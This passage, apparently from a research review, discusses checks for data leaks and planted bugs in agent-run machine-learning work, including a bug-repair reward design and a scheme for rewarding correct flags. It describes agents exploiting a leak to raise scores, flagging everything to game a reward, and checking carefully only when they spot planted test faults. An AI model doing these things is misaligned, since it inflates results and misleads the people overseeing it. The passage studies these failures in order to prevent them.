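| Shuffled labels | Preprocessing that uses test labels, selection on the test set, rows copied by the script before splitting | Duplicates in the raw data, future data, a feature that encodes the answer |
| Trivial baseline | A misleading metric, a model that has learned nothing, some scoring bugs | Leaks, poorly tuned rival methods |
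| Removing the strongest feature | A single column that gives away the answer | Duplicates, selection, leaks spread over several columns |
| Duplicate search | Exact copies in both sets | Altered copies, different images of one person |
| Fresh test set | Duplicates, people in both sets, selection | Faults that the new data share, scoring bugs, weak baselines |

### Trials of checks with agents

There is little evidence on how well agents run these checks themselves. *Spatial Atlas* (2026) tells its agent to look for leaks before training any model by comparing identifiers across the training and test sets, searching for duplicate rows and files, and checking the time order. The paper states that it does not claim these checks find leaks, because nobody has measured their detection rate.

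Under the same instructions, if more than half of the rows overlap, the agent should use the training labels for the matching test rows. That may be a sensible way to win a competition, but it turns a safeguard into a way to exploit the leak. Instructions to check for faults therefore also need to specify what the agent should do when it finds one.

*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) applies the idea behind shuffled labels to agents' conclusions. Agents answered research questions about 11 real datasets, and the experimenters, rather than the agents, compared these answers with the agents' behaviour on noise. A conclusion passed only if the agents clearly answered "yes" and behaved differently on the real data than on noise.

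Five datasets passed both parts and five failed both. On the last, about Californian schools, the agents answered "yes" but behaved too similarly on noise. Asking only whether they were confident would have missed this. A leaky analysis could still pass, because the trial tests whether a conclusion depends on a signal in the data, and a leak can provide one.

Automated searches can also give people many false alarms to check. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that build other agents, scans files and logs for words that might indicate a leak. The scan produced 348 hits across seven tasks, and human readers found no real leak among them. One trigger was the phrase "ground truth", which agents used for test cases they had invented. The developers deliberately made the scan oversensitive, which is reasonable if people read every hit, but such a scan would be a poor basis for an automatic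 penalty.

### Training a model to repair planted bugs

Training, as well as instructions, can change how an agent checks its work. Wu and colleagues trained the small open model Qwen3.5-9B on projects with planted bugs. They first trained it to imitate 3,135 successful repairs by larger models. They then used reinforcement learning on 40 projects, in three stages, each with more altered passages of code than the last.

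In the second and third stages, the reward for a valid repair was

R = 0.5p + 0.5j,

where p is the share of the lost score that the agent recovered and j is the share of the planted bugs that a language model judged fixed. Suppose a project has ten bugs, and fixing six of them restores the whole score. A reward based only on the score is already at its maximum of 1. With credit for each bug, the reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, so the agent can still gain by fixing the other four.

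This reward also removes some of the incentive to inflate a score, because p can't exceed 1. Once the agent matches the working project's score, a leak that raises the measured score further brings no extra reward. Setting that limit requires knowing the right score in advance, and researchers working on an open question don't know it.

The table shows the share of 22 test projects that each version of the model fully repaired.

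| Training | 1 bug | 5 bugs | 10 bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Imitation only | 50.0% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Imitation, then easy projects | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Imitation, then hard projects | 22.7% | 18.2% | 9.1% |
| Imitation, then all three stages | 72.7% | 22.7% | 18.2% |

On projects with one bug, the fully trained model repaired 16 and the original model 3. Imitation alone accounts for 8 of the 13 extra repairs. On projects with ten bugs, full repairs rose only from 0 to 4, but the share of individual bugs fixed rose from 15.0% before training to 25.0% after imitation and 80.9% after all three stages. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have contributed most of the improvement on the harder projects.

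No comparison isolates the effect of giving credit for each bug. The first stage of the full training rewarded mainly the recovered score, and the later stages added credit for each bug while also making the projects harder. The versions trained only on easy or only on hard projects received credit for each bug throughout and still did worse. Wu and colleagues conclude that the gradual increase in difficulty caused the improvement. Their results show that credit for each bug is not enough by itself, but they don't show whether the model would have done as well without it. Testing that would require running the same three stages with a reward based only on the score (R = p).

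The training did make the model better at fixing bugs that the validation score doesn't reveal. The original model fixed 4% of the bugs in the code that formats and writes the final predictions, and the fully trained model fixed 83%. In the project on insulting comments, the original model never opened the faulty file, while the trained model removed the added noise by its sixth turn. The trained model also made an unnecessary but harmless change elsewhere.

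However, the agent never had to decide whether a project was faulty. Every training project contained bugs, the instructions gave the score of the working version, and the agent received a penalty for leaving the code unchanged. A model trained this way might also "repair" projects that have no bugs, but the experiment included no such projects to test this.

### Rewarding correct flags

A more direct approach is to reward an agent for correctly flagging planted faults. Some training projects would contain a fault and others would be clean controls. An agent would gain G points for a correct flag and lose F points for flagging a clean project.

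With the numbers from the earlier penalty calculation, G has to exceed 8 + 5 = 13 points if the agent must both report and repair the fault, and so lose the inflated score. If the agent only has to report the fault and can keep its score, G has to exceed 5 points. Even 13 points is much less than the 65-point penalty in that example, because the experimenters know about every planted fault and don't have to rely on an audit that catches a fifth of them.

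The obvious objection is that agents will learn to flag everything. If a share s of the projects contains a planted fault, flagging every project without looking earns an average of

sG − (1 − s)F

points per project. Without a penalty for false flags, this is always positive. When half of the projects are faulty, setting F equal to G reduces it to zero.

Penalizing false alarms can reverse a ranking of models. On the real sessions in Sun and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.6 Luna with the evidence graph flagged 94% of the cases with a problem, compared with 58% for Kimi K3 and 54% for GLM-5.3. But Luna also flagged 84% of the cases without a problem. If each correct flag adds a point and each false flag subtracts one, Luna scores 10 points per 100 cases with a problem and 100 without, Kimi scores 28 and GLM scores 38.

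Controls also have to be clean. If one of the 16 projects that Wu and colleagues excluded for suspected leaks had served as a control, an agent would have lost points for correctly flagging the leak. Human reviewers could prevent this by reading the flags on controls before the agent loses points.

Even with sound controls, an agent trained on a set where half the projects are faulty may expect faults too often in ordinary work, so most of its flags there could be wrong. Training with fewer faulty projects would help, but it would also give the agent fewer examples of faults to learn from.

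Another objection is that the agent may learn to recognise planted faults and check carefully only in tests. This could happen with BuggyMLE because many of its bugs come with a comment that justifies the change, and a language model rated 21 of the 364 original changes as obvious sabotage. An agent could learn to look for strange comments instead of testing the data. Clean controls can make that shortcut less useful if they contain harmless changes with similar comments, but they can't show whether the agent also checks when nobody has planted anything.

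Wu and colleagues' tests on other tasks are the closest evidence on this point. Their trained model resolved 33.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, up from 24.3% before training. It had therefore learned more than how to spot one style of planted bug, although SWE-bench problems also come with a description of what is wrong. When the model had to write machine-learning solutions from scratch, its average rank among human competitors rose from the 16th to the 18th percentile in one setting and fell from the 24th to the 18th in another, but neither change was statistically reliable. These tests measured the quality of the solutions and did not check whether the agent looked for leaks in its own work.
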